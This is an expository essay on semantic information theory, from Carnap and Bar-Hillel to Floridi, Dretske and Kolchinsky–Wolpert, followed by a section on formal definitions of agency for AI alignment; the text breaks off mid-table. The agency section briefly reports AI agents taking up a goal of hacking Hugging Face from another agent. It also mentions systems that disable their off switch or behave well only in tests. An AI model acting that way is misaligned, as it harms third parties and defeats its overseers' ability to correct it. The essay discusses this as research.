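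A single observation can leave a receiver less certain than before. Suppose the census has shown that a and b are young men. With the weights that favour uniformity, the probability that c is male is 2/3. If the receiver then learns that c is old, and so unlike a and b, the probability that c is male falls to 1/2. The expected inf of finding out c's sex rises from 0.918 to 1. Learning that c is young would have reduced it to 0.811. But Carnap and Bar-Hillel stated that the gain, averaged over all possible results of an observation, is never negative.

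The theory is most useful here because it lets an experimenter compare tests before she uses them. The calculation requires probabilities that connect scores with intelligence, just as Isaac's lists require probabilities that connect signals with the world. It does not require the census language or logical probability, since a psychologist who had estimated the same probabilities from a large sample of people would also have got 0.25.

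### The New Yorker's thermometer

Carnap and Bar-Hillel used expected information to evaluate concepts as well as tests. A New Yorker who calls the weather "warm" above 75 degrees Fahrenheit, "cold" below 40 and "temperate" in between uses all three words fairly often. If he moves to San Francisco, he will call nearly every day "temperate", and his reports will become monotonous. He would do better to draw the lines at 60 and 50 degrees.

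Bar-Hillel and Carnap defined the efficiency of a language as the expected information (inf) in a description of a new case, divided by the most that any comparable language could provide. If 90 per cent of the days in San Francisco are temperate by New York standards and 5 per cent each are warm and cold, a report of the day's weather has an expected inf of about 0.57. Three equally common words would give 1.58, so the efficiency is 36 per cent.

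Efficiency in this sense usually declines as people discover laws. If they learn that no individual has some combination of properties, the language can still describe that combination, but they will never need to. Carnap and Bar-Hillel suggested that scientists might eventually abandon such a language for one with the laws built into its concepts.

This is an attractive account of why people change their concepts, but it covers only one of the reasons. A gardener in San Francisco may want a word for frost because frost is rare and kills her plants. By the efficiency measure, it would be a poor word because she would rarely use it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory has no counterpart to Shannon's fidelity criterion, which lets a user specify that some distinctions matter more to her than others.

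### Multiplication and contradiction

Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, a result many readers have found hard to believe. They counted mathematics as part of logic, and a logical truth holds in every possible case, so it excludes none. The theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in one point also carries no information for someone who already has a complete set of axioms for Euclidean geometry.

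Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted that this sum carries some information in other good senses of the term, perhaps a lot for certain people, but said that those senses are psychological and vary from person to person. In their own semantic sense, the amount of information is what the ideal receiver would gain, and she gains none from the sum because she already knows all of mathematics.

The other result is that a contradiction carries the most information. "a is male and a is not male" excludes all 64 cases, so its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. This is like the detective clearing every suspect, although one of them must be guilty. Carnap and Bar-Hillel commented that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true".

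Both results follow from Bar-Hillel and Carnap's requirement that a sentence carry all the information in whatever it logically implies, so they hold for cont and inf alike. In standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, and every sentence implies every logical truth, so contradictions must carry the most information and logical truths the least. Anyone who wants to avoid these results, as several later philosophers did, has to give up the requirement or change the logic.

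### What the theory leaves out

Carnap and Bar-Hillel did not require information to be true. A census taker's report that a is male has an inf of 1 whether a is male or female. They wrote that it did not concern them whether the information in a sentence was true or scientifically valuable. Like Shannon's theory, theirs therefore can't distinguish a false report of snow from a true one, but unlike Shannon's, it represents what the report claims about the weather.

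The measures also leave out what a sentence is about. "a is male" and "c is old" differ in content because they exclude different cases, but both have a cont of 1/2 and an inf of 1. When Carnap and Bar-Hillel reduced the set of excluded cases to a number, they discarded the subject matter, which is most of what people mean by "what a sentence says". They clearly distinguished information from amount of information, and a reader could learn who is male only from the former.

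Even the set of excluded cases preserves only part of a sentence's meaning. Two sentences have the same content whenever they are true in the same cases, so "a is male" has the same content as "a is male, and b is either young or not young". The calculation also doesn't depend on what "male" and "young" mean. If the census recorded left-handedness and bicycle ownership instead, every number would be the same.

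The meanings of the properties do matter if the properties are logically connected. The count of 64 cases assumes that they are independent, which is correct for sex and age. If the census also recorded whether each person was a grandmother, a mechanical count would include cases with male grandmothers. Carnap and Bar-Hillel mentioned this assumption in a footnote and referred to an article in which Carnap added rules, called meaning postulates, for such connections. Somebody who already knows what the words mean has to write these rules.

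Treating each property and its opposite as equals has a similar effect. If one of the properties is being over a hundred years old, then before any evidence "a is over a hundred" carries one unit of information, just like "a is male". Most people would find the first much more surprising because they know something about how long humans live. With the weights that favour uniformity, the receiver would gradually learn from examples that few people live that long, but with equal weights she never would.

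The theory also leaves out actual speakers and listeners. Carnap and Bar-Hillel described two ways a sentence may convey different information to two people who both hear it perfectly. They may interpret it as belonging to different languages, or they may judge it in light of different evidence. The theory can handle different evidence, since one can calculate the inf of a sentence relative to what each person knows, provided that each reasons like the ideal receiver, but it assumes that everyone interprets the language the same way.

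Carnap and Bar-Hillel had therefore left out much of the everyday concept. Carnap's standards allow this in an explication, but they also require the explication to be fruitful. The two expected their theory to help with the design of experiments and psychological tests, and suggested that psychologists could apply it more readily than Shannon's. But they also described it as "nothing more than a certain ramification of the Theory of Inductive Probability". Their theorems are mostly consequences of the rules of probability, rewritten in terms of cont and inf. Shannon's source-coding theorem showed that entropy is the answer to a question people could ask without knowing about entropy, and none of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theorems does the same for cont or inf.

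The closest thing to such a theorem came later, from Kelly. Suppose a gambler sees the test scores of people like Jones and bets at fair odds on whether each is bright, average or dull. If she divides her money according to the probabilities given the score, her wealth grows in the long run by 0.25 doublings per bet on average, which is the expected information in the test. She will do this well only if the probabilities in the table match the actual frequencies among the people she bets on, which logical probability does not guarantee.

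## What has come of semantic information since 1952?

Kelly's gambler can profit only from reports that are true more often than chance, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures do not depend on truth and rank contradictions highest. By these measures, "A triangle has four sides" has more content than "The earth has only one moon". The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), took this example as a sign that something had gone badly wrong. He called the problem, with "a little hyperbole", the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox.

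Others had avoided the problem by excluding contradictions or simply assigning them a value of zero. Floridi wanted a theory that explained why the value should be zero. He argued that information has to be true, and that false information is no more a kind of information than a false policeman is a kind of policeman.

### Distance from the facts

Floridi's example has three individuals and two properties, so it is the village census with different labels. A complete description of the village consists of six simple statements, and just one of the 64 possible descriptions is right. Floridi scored every other sentence by its discrepancy from the facts, written ϑ (theta), which runs from −1 to +1:

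- If a description is false, ϑ = −e/l, where l is the number of simple statements in it and e is the number that are wrong.
- If a sentence is true but vague, ϑ = n/64, where n is the number of cases in which it would be true.
- The complete and correct description has a ϑ of 0, a logical truth +1 and a contradiction −1.

The informativeness of the sentence is then 1 − ϑ².

| Sentence | ϑ | Informativeness |
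|---|---|---|
| Complete description, all correct | 0 | 1 |
| Complete description, one statement wrong | −1/6 | 0.97 |
| Complete description, three statements wrong | −1/2 | 0.75 |
| "a is male", if true | +1/2 | 0.75 |
| Logical truth | +1 | 0 |
| Contradiction | −1 | 0 |

The description with one mistake scores 0.97 for informativeness, although Floridi does not count it as information. He separates informativeness from information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason for doing so. If 200 guests will attend a dinner, the caterer is better off hearing "201", which is false, than "between 100 and 200", which is true.

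Shannon showed that his three requirements for H determine its formula, except for the choice of unit. Floridi's conditions also allow only one formula, but mainly because one of them requires informativeness to change at a linear rate as ϑ changes. Only a quadratic formula does that, so imposing this condition is close to choosing the square directly.

Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argued that Floridi had not removed the paradox. "a is male and a is not male" consists of two statements, one of which must be true. If we count errors, ϑ is −1/2 and the contradiction gets an informativeness of 0.75, the same as the true sentence "a is male". Floridi could reply that he counted errors only in sentences that might have been true, and assigned −1 to contradictions separately. But then contradictions score zero because he decided that they should, as others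 had before him.

Coghill's other complaint is harder to answer. A complete description that is wrong on all six points has a ϑ of −1 and an informativeness of zero. But Floridi's own conditions reserve a ϑ of −1 for contradictions and require every false but possible sentence to have an informativeness above zero.

Coghill's replacement uses separate axes for truth and falsehood, and it does give contradictions and logical truths zero. It also gives every sentence the same score as its denial, so the denial of the complete correct description gets the highest possible score, although it is false and excludes only one of the 64 cases. Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two guards, one of whom always lies. Someone who knows that she is talking to the liar can learn as much from him as from the truthful guard. This is right, but the reader of a false census report doesn't usually know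 that it is false. If she did, she could work out exactly what she wanted to know from the denial, but only because of that extra knowledge.

Several philosophers have instead dropped the requirement that information be true and measured how close a sentence comes to the whole truth, so that a false sentence can be quite informative. *How Semantic Information G Measure Relates to Distortion, Freshness, Purposiveness, and Efficiency* (2023) describes a measure that assigns negative information to a wrong hypothesis and includes Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure as a special case. There are now many ways to avoid the paradox, and it is hard to choose between them because the main test is whether the scores look right.

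### Can a deduction tell anyone anything?

Carnap and Bar-Hillel also concluded that logical truths carry no information, which means that a valid deduction never adds information to its premises. In the early 1970s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka tried to show how it could. He extended their theory, which covered languages that can only ascribe properties to individuals, to languages that can also express relations, such as "older than" or "knows".

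In these richer languages a contradiction can be hard to find. Suppose a report says that every inhabitant of a village has an older neighbor there, so the village has infinitely many inhabitants. It also says that no three inhabitants all know one another and no three are all strangers. Someone who considers the inhabitants three at a time may notice nothing wrong. But any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, so no such village can exist.

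Hintikka sorted descriptions by their depth, which is roughly the number of individuals one has to consider together. He calculated a sentence's surface information by spreading weight over all the descriptions of a given depth that show no contradiction at that depth, and its depth information by giving weight only to descriptions that really are possible. When a deduction exposes a hidden contradiction in a description, the weight on that description moves to the others. The person who made the deduction has learned something, because she had been treating an impossible case as possible.

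Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver would have only depth information. The distinction matters for anyone else because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can decide, for every sentence of such a language, whether it is a contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hintikka's attempt "technically heroic if ultimately unsuccessful". The main difficulty is that a deduction adds surface information only if it requires someone to consider more individuals together. In the census language, and in logic that uses only words like "and", "or" and "not", no contradictions are hidden in this way, so deductions add nothing. One can write the rules and clues of a Sudoku in such a logic, so Hintikka's theory implies that the solver learns nothing from solving it, however long it takes her.

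### A signal that cannot be wrong

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske returned to Shannon's theory to ask what a signal must be like for someone to gain knowledge from it. He answered that a signal carries the information that it has snowed, for example, if the probability of snow given the signal is exactly 1, and would be less than 1 for the receiver without the signal.

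Dretske required a signal to give what it reports a probability of 1, because he thought information should survive copying. If 0.95 were enough, a telegram could carry the information that it had snowed by making snow 95 per cent probable, and a clerk's note could carry the information that the telegram reported snow by making that 95 per cent probable. But the note might make snow itself only about 90 per cent probable, and so would not carry the information that it had snowed. With a probability of 1 at each step, it would.

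The requirement is very strict. On the noisy channel that flips one digit in a hundred, each received digit provides 0.919 bits on average, but no received 0 carries the information that a 0 was sent. Dretske softened the requirement by treating some conditions as fixed, so that a barometer can carry information about air pressure even though its needle could in principle be stuck.

Even with these conditions fixed, a signal can carry the information that it has snowed only if it has snowed. Dretske wanted to use information to explain what beliefs are about, but beliefs can be false. He suggested that a mental state gets its content during a learning period. A child sees snow in good light, and a teacher corrects her until some state of her brain occurs only when there is snow. Later a field of cotton produces the same state, and she falsely believes that it is snow.

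The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the probabilities don't determine when the learning period ends. If cotton would have produced the same state while the child was learning, then that state indicated snow or cotton all along, and she makes no mistake when cotton produces it later. Isaac's lists of logarithms don't require a probability of 1, but they have much the same problem accounting for falsehood.

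Some philosophers have used evolution to explain how a signal can misrepresent the world. Frogs snap at small black spots because such spots were usually flies in their ancestors' surroundings. On this view, a spot means a fly even when it is a pellet, so the frog can be wrong. The physicists Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that this makes meaning depend on a system's past, so the account can't be applied to an artificial cell with no evolutionary history. They propose looking instead at what the information does for the system from the present onward.

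### Information a system needs in order to persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to continue existing. To measure it, they imagine destroying some of the system's information about its environment and ask how this would affect its survival.

Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If we moved each bird to a different forest with just as much food, its memory would be intact but would no longer match the hiding places, and more of the birds would die within a year than if they had stayed. Swapping rocks between fields, or hurricanes between equally warm stretches of ocean, would make hardly any difference to how long they last. The birds' information about their surroundings therefore has a high value for their survival, while that of the rocks and hurricanes has a low value.

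The measurement has four steps:

1. Choose the system, the environment, a period of time and the probabilities of their starting states. Also choose a viability function, which measures how well the system has kept itself in existence by the end of the period.
2. Calculate the system's viability if everything runs as it actually would.
3. Scramble the information by merging states of the environment, so that the system can no longer distinguish between them, and calculate the viability again. Repeat this for every way of merging states.
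4. Among the scrambled versions that leave viability unchanged, find the one with the least mutual information between system and environment. That remaining mutual information is the amount of semantic information.

Their worked example is an agent in a row of five places, with food equally likely to be in any one of them. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which is log2 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. But it can eat anything within one place of where it stands, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These three cases have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and an entropy of 1.37 bits. So about 59 per cent of the agent's information is semantic.

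The farmer who did not need to distinguish rain from snow saved bits in the same way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare their curve of viability against information to the curves of rate-distortion theory. Survival replaces the fidelity criterion, and this new criterion is supposed to belong to the system, not to a customer.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory allows for error without reference to history. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if its information were scrambled, so the information has a negative value, a case that Dretske's definition does not cover.

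Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the choice of viability function to the scientist, and they use the negative of the entropy of the system's own state. Living things occupy a tiny fraction of the states their atoms could be in, so a system with high entropy is very unlikely to be alive. But low entropy doesn't guarantee life, and a system could keep its entropy low while turning from a rhinoceros into a human. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that viability is less arbitrary than a goal an observer assigns, because it makes sense for any physical system and nearly every goal requires survival.

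Pacific salmon swim up rivers to spawn and then die, so the information that guides them upstream shortens their lives. Its value is negative if the system is one fish, and presumably positive if the system is the whole population over several generations. Both answers are reasonable, but the theory has no rule for choosing between them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the system and period for which the amount or value of semantic information is greatest, but they left the details to future work.

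Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, dropped viability and counted any change that scrambling makes to a system's future. This removes one arbitrary choice, but also the reason for calling the result meaning, since information can change what happens to a rock without mattering to it.

### Foragers with faulty sensors

Five years later, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the theory to something like an animal. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* simulates a forager that moves across a square at constant speed and burns fuel. The forager turns towards food within range of its sensor, collects food within a shorter distance, and dies when its fuel runs out.

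The researchers scrambled the forager's information by making its sensor less accurate. They tried 200 levels of noise and ran 10,000 simulations at each. As they added noise, the forager's average lifetime stayed almost the same up to a certain point, which they called the semantic threshold, and then fell steeply.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the distance at which the forager can sense food and the distance at which it can collect it. Suppose it can sense food twice as far away as it can collect it. It can then set off up to 30 degrees to either side of the right direction and still pass close enough to collect the food. Picking out that sixth of a full circle takes log2 6, or about 2.6 bits for each piece of food. More information than this hardly helps the forager, and with less it misses food. Neither its speed nor its rate of burning fuel affects the threshold. Sowinski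 and colleagues found the same threshold for three other ways of searching, including a random walk.

The result is clear and the simulations confirm it, but the researchers derived the threshold from geometry, and one could state it in degrees without mentioning information. They hoped the result might help explain how agents arise, since below the threshold each additional bit lengthens the forager's life. That hope seems premature, because they built the sensor, the steering and the need for fuel into the model.

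The calculation was also feasible only because Sowinski and colleagues considered a small part of the problem, the direction of the nearest piece of food. They warn that the full calculation may be intractable for realistic systems. They describe viability as internal to the system, although Kolchinsky, a co-author, had written in 2018 that the scientist decides on it. In this model, viability is the forager's expected lifetime, which is a natural measure but one that the researchers chose.

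Others have since used the same framework. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies it to drug delivery, with the drug's effectiveness in place of survival, and notes that the result depends strictly on when one measures it. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) considers it for a model planet and concludes that practical use requires simpler definitions of viability and simpler ways of scrambling. So far the evidence comes mainly from models, but *The Physics of Life* (2025), which reviews such work, describes possible experiments with flow reactors, synthetic cells and artificial particles that process information.

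Sowinski and colleagues measured the flow of information by transfer entropy, which is how much the state of one thing helps to predict the next state of another, given the other's present state. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) points out that such prediction is not the same as cause. Scrambling the sensor meets much of this objection, because it shows directly what happens when the connection fails. The 2026 paper itself claims that a system needs informative connections to its surroundings if the challenges it faces are unpredictable, they require different responses, and the right response can't come about in another way.

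### Semantic communication

Engineers now use "semantic communication" for systems in which the receiver needs the meaning of a message, or enough of it to do some task, rather than the exact symbols. This is roughly Weaver's semantic level, treated as a specific design problem. They know the older work. *Semantics-Empowered Communication* (2022) calls Carnap's theory an inspiring extension of Shannon's and lists several later measures, and *Engineering Semantic Communication* (2022) explains why neither cont nor inf is an ideal measure.

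In a well-known system from 2021, Huiqiang Xie and colleagues trained neural networks at both ends of a simulated noisy channel so that the receiver would produce a sentence close to the one sent. They used text from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The system didn't rely on cont or inf. They measured success by how many short runs of words the two sentences shared, and by a similarity score from a separate language model. On very noisy channels, the system did much better than conventional methods that compress a text and then protect it with an error-correcting code.

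The comparison is weaker evidence about meaning than it seems. A conventional code based on letter frequencies ignores most of the structure of English, which Shannon's theory allows a code to exploit. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better statistical model of the language. Shannon's theorems also concern long messages, and single sentences are short. The measures of success can miss differences in meaning, too. "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is closed" share most of their words, and a language model may rate them as similar, but they mean opposite things to a driver.

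Theorems about semantic information have come more slowly. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) proposed a theory for Weaver's two upper levels that, like Shannon's, describes what happens as messages become very long. In *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024), Kai Niu and Ping Zhang proved counterparts of Shannon's theorems on source coding, noisy channels and distortion. They started from a list of which messages mean the same and defined semantic entropy as the entropy that remains when synonyms count as a single message.

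If "rain" and "snow" were synonyms in the weather station's reports, the semantic entropy would be 1.5 bits per report instead of 1.75. Shannon's 1948 theory gives the same rate for the farmer, whose fidelity criterion treats the two words alike. The semantic source-coding theorem is correct and may be convenient, but it seems to be a special case of what Shannon had already proved. It also requires someone who knows the language to supply the list of synonyms.

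### Psychology again

Carnap and Bar-Hillel expected psychologists to find their concept easier to apply than Shannon's, but cont and inf do not seem to have led to any series of experiments comparable to those of the 1950s.

One reason is that cont and inf measure how much information an ideal receiver would gain. A psychologist who studies why some problems are harder than others, or what a listener fails to notice, is interested in how people differ from that receiver.

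Carnap and Bar-Hillel's calculation for Jones's intelligence test fared better, although others worked it out without using their language and weights. In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how much the experimenter can expect it to reduce her uncertainty. He used Shannon's formula with probabilities that express her prior beliefs.

In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater applied the same idea to a famous reasoning problem. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and must say which they would turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The logically correct answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or only A. Oaksford and Chater showed that if the things a rule mentions are rare, as they often are in everyday life, turning over the 4 can be expected to provide more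 information than turning over the 7. On this account, the common answer is a sensible way to investigate a rule rather than simply a mistake.

So psychologists found a use for expected information about a hypothesis, which is close to what Carnap and Bar-Hillel had hoped. But they took the probabilities from people's beliefs and experience, and did not need state-descriptions.

### Why was Shannon's measure more fruitful?

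The small languages of the 1952 theory were a real limitation, though probably not the decisive reason it found few applications. A theory that can't express "older than" is of little use for newspapers, and in English the number of possible cases would be infinite. But Hintikka extended the theory to languages with relations, and this did not lead to many more applications.

The decline of inductive logic did more damage. Carnap hoped that logic would determine how probable a sentence is before any evidence, or at least narrow down the answers. But in 1952 he published a range of inductive methods, one for each value of a number λ, which sets how slowly the receiver learns from experience. Suppose there is one property, and all ten individuals examined so far have it. Measured by inf, the information in the sentence "the eleventh individual has it" is 0.126 if λ is 2, 0.415 if λ is 10, and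 1 if λ is infinite. Logic alone doesn't determine which of these numbers is right, and many people who work with probabilities came to treat them as degrees of a person's belief or as frequencies. This removed the grounds for claiming that cont and inf measure what a sentence says regardless of who hears it.

This explanation also has a limit, since the theories of Floridi, Dretske, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't use logical probability and have not been nearly as fruitful as Shannon's either. These theories lack a result like the source-coding theorem. There are theorems about semantic information, such as the proof in *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) that the total average semantic information in a process equals its statistical complexity, a measure of how much of its past the process stores. But like Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theorems, this result only connects one defined quantity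 with another.

A theorem like Shannon's requires a task, and a sentence has no single task. Weststeijn (2022), in *The Relation Between Shannon Information and Semantic Information*, remarks that it seems strange to ask how much semantic information there is in "The milk is in the fridge". The question makes more sense if we know that someone is looking for the milk and has four places to search. Where researchers have specified a task, they have obtained definite numbers, such as the 0.25 units for Jones's test or the 2.6 bits for the forager.

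Setting a task isn't enough. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose one that applies to every living thing, but their theory has produced few results so far, partly because the calculations are so large. Shannon also had the advantage that the same number works for every user who wants the message intact, because a good code makes every kind of error rare at once. Users who care about different parts of the message need different numbers, as the farmer and the road crew did. Beyond those numbers, there seems to be no fact about how much a weather report means to all of them.

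## What do formal definitions of agency leave out?

Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of agency. Each gives an exact number or classification, but they leave out much of what people working on alignment want to know. One might have expected them to be more successful than the theories of semantic information, because an agent, unlike a sentence, seems to have a goal of its own.

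### Five things to know about an agent

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, gives an example of why the question matters. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and they got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. The paper calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has goals or beliefs, and what they are.

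Someone responsible for such agents would want to know at least five things:

- Which goal the system pursues.
- Whether the goal persists in new situations. A system that behaves well in tests may have a goal that only happens to produce good behaviour there.
- Whether the system represents the goal internally, where someone might read it without waiting for the system to act.
- How the system responds to correction, for example when its developers tell it to stop or try to retrain it.
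- Where the agent ends and its environment begins. In the Hugging Face case, the agent could be one running program or the whole group.

### Expected utility

Economists usually model an agent as maximising expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if she had such a function. Suppose a woman likes apples best and cherries least, and doesn't mind whether she gets a banana or a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of a cherry. If an apple counts as 1 and a cherry as 0, a banana counts as 0.7.

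Here the woman's preferences determine a complete ranking of the fruits, including how much she would risk for each. The ranking seems to show which goal she has, but it depends on knowing her preferences first. An alignment researcher doesn't start with a list of an AI system's preferences and has to infer them from what the system does.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that it is always possible to find a utility function that fits something's behaviour, so finding one is uninformative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites him for the point that many kinds of behaviour trivially count as maximising utility, even that of an "agent" that does nothing at all. A stone achieves the maximum if the history in which it lies still has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. The same is true of a twitching robot if the history that contains exactly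 its twitches has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0.

Describing any behaviour as utility maximisation requires a utility function over whole histories. Suppose a trader pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. She ends up with the fruit she started with and three pence less. If utility depends only on the fruit and money she holds, and more money is better, no utility function makes these trades sensible. A utility function over histories can, by assigning high utility to the swapping itself. Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it is applied to histories of actions.

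Shah's argument doesn't show that expected utility theory is empty. The statement "this system maximises some utility function" excludes nothing until someone restricts which functions are allowed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise says that stronger results usually need such restrictions. These restrictions, like Shannon's fidelity criterion, have to come from outside the theory.

Unless utility functions are restricted, one fitted to a system's past behaviour doesn't predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, a function that rewards a stone for lying still until noon fits the morning perfectly, whatever the stone does in the afternoon. The theory also doesn't require the system to store anything like a utility function. Nor does maximising utility determine whether a system accepts correction, since a system that lets its developers switch it off and one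 that disables the switch each maximise a different utility function. Xu and Rivera add that the theory usually treats the agent's decisions as uncaused, although a real agent is part of its environment, which can influence it.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv took a measure of agents directly from Shannon. They wanted to know "how much control or influence" an agent has, and they called the answer its empowerment. It is the capacity of the channel that leads from the agent's actions to its later observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their formula as

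empowerment = max I(A1, …, An; On),

where A1 to An are the agent's next n actions, On is what it observes straight after them, I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions at random.

Suppose an agent has four buttons, and each puts a different picture on a screen. The picture always reveals which button the agent pressed, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If two buttons produced the same picture, there would be only three distinct outcomes, and empowerment would fall to 1.58 bits. If the buttons changed a picture in another room, where the agent could never see it, empowerment would be zero. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the measure combines how much an agent can influence with how much of that influence it can perceive.

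Empowerment is calculated from the possible actions, the possible observations and the probabilities that connect them. The agent's goals and actual behaviour don't affect it. If four buttons each show a different picture, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment whether it wants to see the first picture, wants to avoid it or doesn't care which one it sees. An agent that never presses a button has the same 2 bits as one that presses them all day, because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. It therefore describes an agent's situation more than the agent itself.

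*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far the empowerment measure can mislead a designer who wants an AI assistant to give people more power. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks the way to every goal but lets her flip seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each move she can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and clears the way to the goals. She can then reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves, or reach none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant built to maximise her empowerment would therefore give her the switches and block her goals.

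Adding her goal as an extra variable does not fully solve the problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. Suppose she has one of two equally likely goals and achieves it nine times in ten. The rest of the time she fails in a way that gives no clue about what she wanted, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose the outcomes are swapped, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other nine times in ten. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out her goal just as well, even though she never gets what she wants.

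Mutual information doesn't depend on which goal is paired with which outcome, just as Shannon's encoder could pair messages with signals arbitrarily. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can distinguish the crossed wires from the normal ones only with a measure that takes a list of candidate goals, which someone has to write, and the probability of attaining each.

### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as any valve, but the paper calls this optimal by accident, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

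Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30.

An experimenter can change these conditions and give the mouse time to learn about the change. If she puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. If she leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, it should also head left, because it will usually end up on the right. A mouse that heads right from habit will keep heading right in both cases.

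The method takes a list of variables, a list of the mechanisms that govern them (such as how slippery the ice is), and the results of such experiments. From these it produces a graph that marks which variables are decisions and which are the objectives that the decisions serve.

This definition is more informative about new situations than expected utility is, because it concerns what a system would do if things were different. Psychologists use a similar test. In an example from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), experimenters teach a rat where to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it has a goal and not just a habit.

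The verdict on whether a system is an agent covers only the changes that somebody tried, though, and it does not give the direction of the system's goal. A mouse that disliked cheese would also change its route when the cheese moved, so a graph of what responds to what would look the same for it as for a mouse that liked cheese. A system that adapts may also respond to correction in any way. If an experimenter starts closing a door whenever the mouse heads for the cheese, a mouse that gives up and a mouse that learns to jam the door have both adapted.

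By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater. The same reasoning applies to most reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial, error and reward. Their policy (the rule for choosing actions) is frozen once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

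They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. It is less convenient for someone supervising a frozen policy after training. Agents built on language models are probably a mixed case. Their weights are also frozen, but they can change what they do after reading that a tool now works differently, so many of them would presumably count as agents in their own right under this definition.

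### The mouse that avoids cheese

Kenton's co-author Matt MacDermott later led work on a measure of goal-directedness that gives degrees instead of a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and measures how much it helps.

The calculation has four steps:

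1. Choose the decisions to study and a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For every average utility that some behaviour could achieve, from the worst to the best, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a family of model behaviours that assume nothing about the system except how well it does.
3. Find the member of the family that best predicts what the system actually does.
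4. Subtract the accuracy of a blind guess.

Write q for a member of the family, d for a decision, s for what the system knew when it made the decision, and k for the number of options. The score is then

max over q of the average of Σ [log q(d | s) − log(1/k)],

where the sum is over the system's decisions, the average is over what it actually does, and the logarithms are natural ones.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese, equally likely to be on its left or right, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a blind guess. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

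The family of models also includes behaviours that do worse than chance, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is perfectly predictable too and scores the same 0.69.

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Score | Score with a sign |
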